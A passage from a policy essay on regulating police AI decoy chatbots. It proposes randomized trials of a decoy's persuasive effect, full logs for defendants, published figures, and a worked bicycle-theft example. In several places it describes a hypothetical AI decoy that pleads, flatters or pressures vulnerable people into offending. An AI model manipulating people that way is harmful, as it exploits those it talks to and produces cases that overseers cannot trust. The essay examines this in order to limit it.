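Before using a decoy on suspects, its operator should measure how many people it talks into something they would not otherwise do. The operator would randomly assign half of a group of volunteers to talk to the decoy and the other half to a neutral script, which makes the same offer once, in fixed words, with no follow-up after the answer. The difference between the shares of each group who accept the offer would be the decoy's persuasive effect.

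The volunteers need something mildly wrong but harmless to do. In one possible design, they earn money for a small task, and another "participant", played by the decoy or the script, offers to help them claim an extra £2 that the rules forbid. The researchers pay the £2, so nobody else loses money. Volunteers would agree in advance that the study may conceal its purpose, and an ethics committee would approve the study. Afterwards, the researchers would explain the deception. Akbulut and colleagues did this with a video, a written explanation and a quiz to check whether people had understood.

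Scanning transcripts for manipulative phrases cannot replace this test, because the number of such phrases did not reliably predict how much people were swayed. Conversations with simulated suspects, a cheaper method that vendors may prefer, cannot replace it either. Akbulut and colleagues warn that the quality of such tests depends on the quality of the simulation. They also found differences between Britain, the United States and India, so a decoy that passes in one country may need to be tested again in another.

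The test needs a large sample. If 20% of people accept the neutral script's offer, the operator would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. A much smaller study would often find no significant difference even if the decoy were quite persuasive, so that result shouldn't be enough for a decoy to pass. The operator should instead set a limit in advance, say 3 percentage points, and show that the decoy's effect is very probably below it. If both groups accept 20% of the time, 1,100 people in each would leave a margin of error of about 3.3 points, which is too wide. With 5,000 in each, the margin falls to about 1.6.

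A decoy can also harm a few people without changing the average much. If it leaves most volunteers unaffected but raises acceptance from 20% to 90% among the loneliest 2%, the overall rate rises by only 1.4 points, which even the larger test could miss. Researchers should therefore recruit additional volunteers who are lonely or short of money, and read the conversations of everyone who first refused and then gave in.

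The test is better at identifying bad decoys than safe ones. If a decoy doubles the number of people who break a minor rule, its operator has no good reason to assume that it will not affect their decisions about more serious offences. A good result would not prove that the decoy is safe, since nobody knows how claiming a forbidden £2 compares with buying a stolen bicycle or planning an attack.

### Records for the defence and figures for the public

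The operator should keep every message on every channel and record whether the model or an officer wrote it. A defendant also needs the instructions, the exact model version, any information the decoy had about him, the recorded grounds for suspicion and the officer's approvals. Discarded drafts are worth keeping too, because they may show that the model repeatedly drafted pleas before someone stopped it.

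The FBI guidelines already require "an accurate recording of all online communication" in one narrow situation, when agents continue contact with a suspect for up to 30 days while they wait for approval (U.S. Department of Justice). The same duty should apply to every AI decoy from its first message. To make later edits detectable, the operator could send a digital fingerprint of each day's log to a court or regulator. Any change to the log would produce a fingerprint that doesn't match the one on file.

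The defence may also want to run the decoy again, because a hundred test conversations could show how often the same instructions lead to pressure, not just what happened to Daniel. Vendors regularly retire old models, so police contracts should require them to keep the model available until any appeal has ended. A judge can protect a trade secret by limiting who sees the instructions, but if the vendor will not let even the defence's expert examine them, the prosecution should not be able to use the conversation. In the AI Act's explanatory text, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 59* refers to a "significant degree of power imbalance" when police use certain AI systems, and secret instructions would make that imbalance worse.

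People who are never charged will not see any of these records, so the public needs figures for the whole operation. The UK shows that a country can publish some figures and still run covert operations. According to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report*, public authorities made just under 360,000 authorisations across all investigatory powers in 2023, and inspectors carried out 386 inspections. But a count of authorisations reveals little about AI decoys, because a single authorisation might cover one suspect or 10,000. The FBI's review committee writes an annual summary of the operations it has considered, but the summary goes only to officials and need not include the number of people agents approached.

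For each type of offence, operators should publish how many people their decoys wrote to, how many replied, how many received an offer, and how many accepted or refused it. They should also publish the number of reports and arrests, and the number of cases in which police found evidence of offending that predated the decoy. Fixed definitions would prevent an operator from choosing the most flattering success rate. If an operation is still running or involved only a few people, the operator could delay its figures or combine them with those from other operations.

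### What the rules would cost

Offenders would learn these rules and use them to spot decoys. A careful thief might wait for every buyer to mention stolen goods first, or refuse once to see whether the buyer gives up. But a thief who never says what he is selling will lose customers, and one who refuses as a test must come back if he wants the sale, at which point the decoy can resume. Criminals may also adapt to the published rules less than police fear, because their genuine customers don't follow them. Police can publish the rules and still keep the names, pictures and prices of active personas secret.

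Passive decoys will miss some dangerous people. In the invented example with 10,000 people, the persuasive decoy found 20 more active offenders than the passive one. Police might accept serious drawbacks to catch another 20 people who abuse children. But the persuasive decoy also reported about 495 more people who were not offending, and investigating them takes time that police could spend looking for the 20 in other ways. If lives are at risk, there is a good argument for an emergency exception like the FBI Director's, which lets agents make an offer without the usual evidence about the suspect. The exception should not let a decoy plead or flatter, because police need to know whether the person who says yes was already planning something, especially when they are desperately searching for a bomber.

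At $10 per volunteer, a trial of a decoy with two groups of 1,100 people would cost $22,000, and one with two groups of 5,000 would cost $100,000, plus staff. Pinal County's contract for Overwatch was worth $360,000. A small police department could not afford its own trial, but the vendor could test each version once and share the results with every customer. Because the vendor has an interest in a good result, an independent body should run the trial or at least check it, as Zaia proposed for predictive software.

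Frequent updates are a harder problem. If every small change to the instructions needed a new trial, operators would stop improving their decoys or stop reporting changes. A short trial may be enough when an operator corrects a persona's slang, but a new model, a new kind of offence or a new way of making offers should require a full trial.

### Kit and Daniel under the rules

In the second version of the bicycle story, Kit should never have written to Daniel. Daniel had only asked a question about brakes, so the police would have had no grounds for suspicion to record.

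Suppose a theft victim had recognised her bicycle in one of Daniel's old advertisements. He may have bought it without knowing it was stolen, but police can check the advertisement, and a magistrate authorises Kit to talk to him for up to five days. Kit asks what bicycles he has for sale. Daniel mentions repairs and then the job he has just lost. Kit says it is sorry to hear that and goes back to bicycles. It does not ask how he will pay his rent, and the five-day limit rules out three weeks of friendly conversation.

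Daniel has still not mentioned stolen goods, so Kit cannot raise them itself. The officer in charge decides that the advertisement is not strong enough evidence for the exception, and the conversation ends on the fifth day without an offer. Police can still ask Daniel where he got the victim's bicycle.

If they also had messages in which Daniel had arranged to buy from a known thief, the officer could approve one offer, in which Kit says a friend is selling a stolen bicycle for £150. The message would not mention rent or what Daniel could earn by reselling it. If Daniel replies, "No, that's not for me," Kit must stop. It cannot lower the price to £80, invent a friend in debt or ask for a favour, and no other persona can try again. Daniel's reply then counts as a refusal in the published figures.

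If he writes two weeks later to ask whether the bicycle is still for sale, Kit passes the message to the officer, who may approve a reply. His return is evidence that he is willing to buy the bicycle, although Kit gave him the idea.

The first version of the story needs few changes. Police have recorded several reports of stolen bicycles on the site, and a magistrate has authorised an ordinary advertisement there. Daniel answers it, asks whether Kit ever gets stolen bicycles, and says that he pays £150 each and resells them. The officer reads the exchange and approves Kit's reply, that a friend has one, before Kit sends it. Daniel asks where to meet, and the officer approves a time and place. Daniel arrives with the money, and police begin looking for the bicycles he said he had resold.
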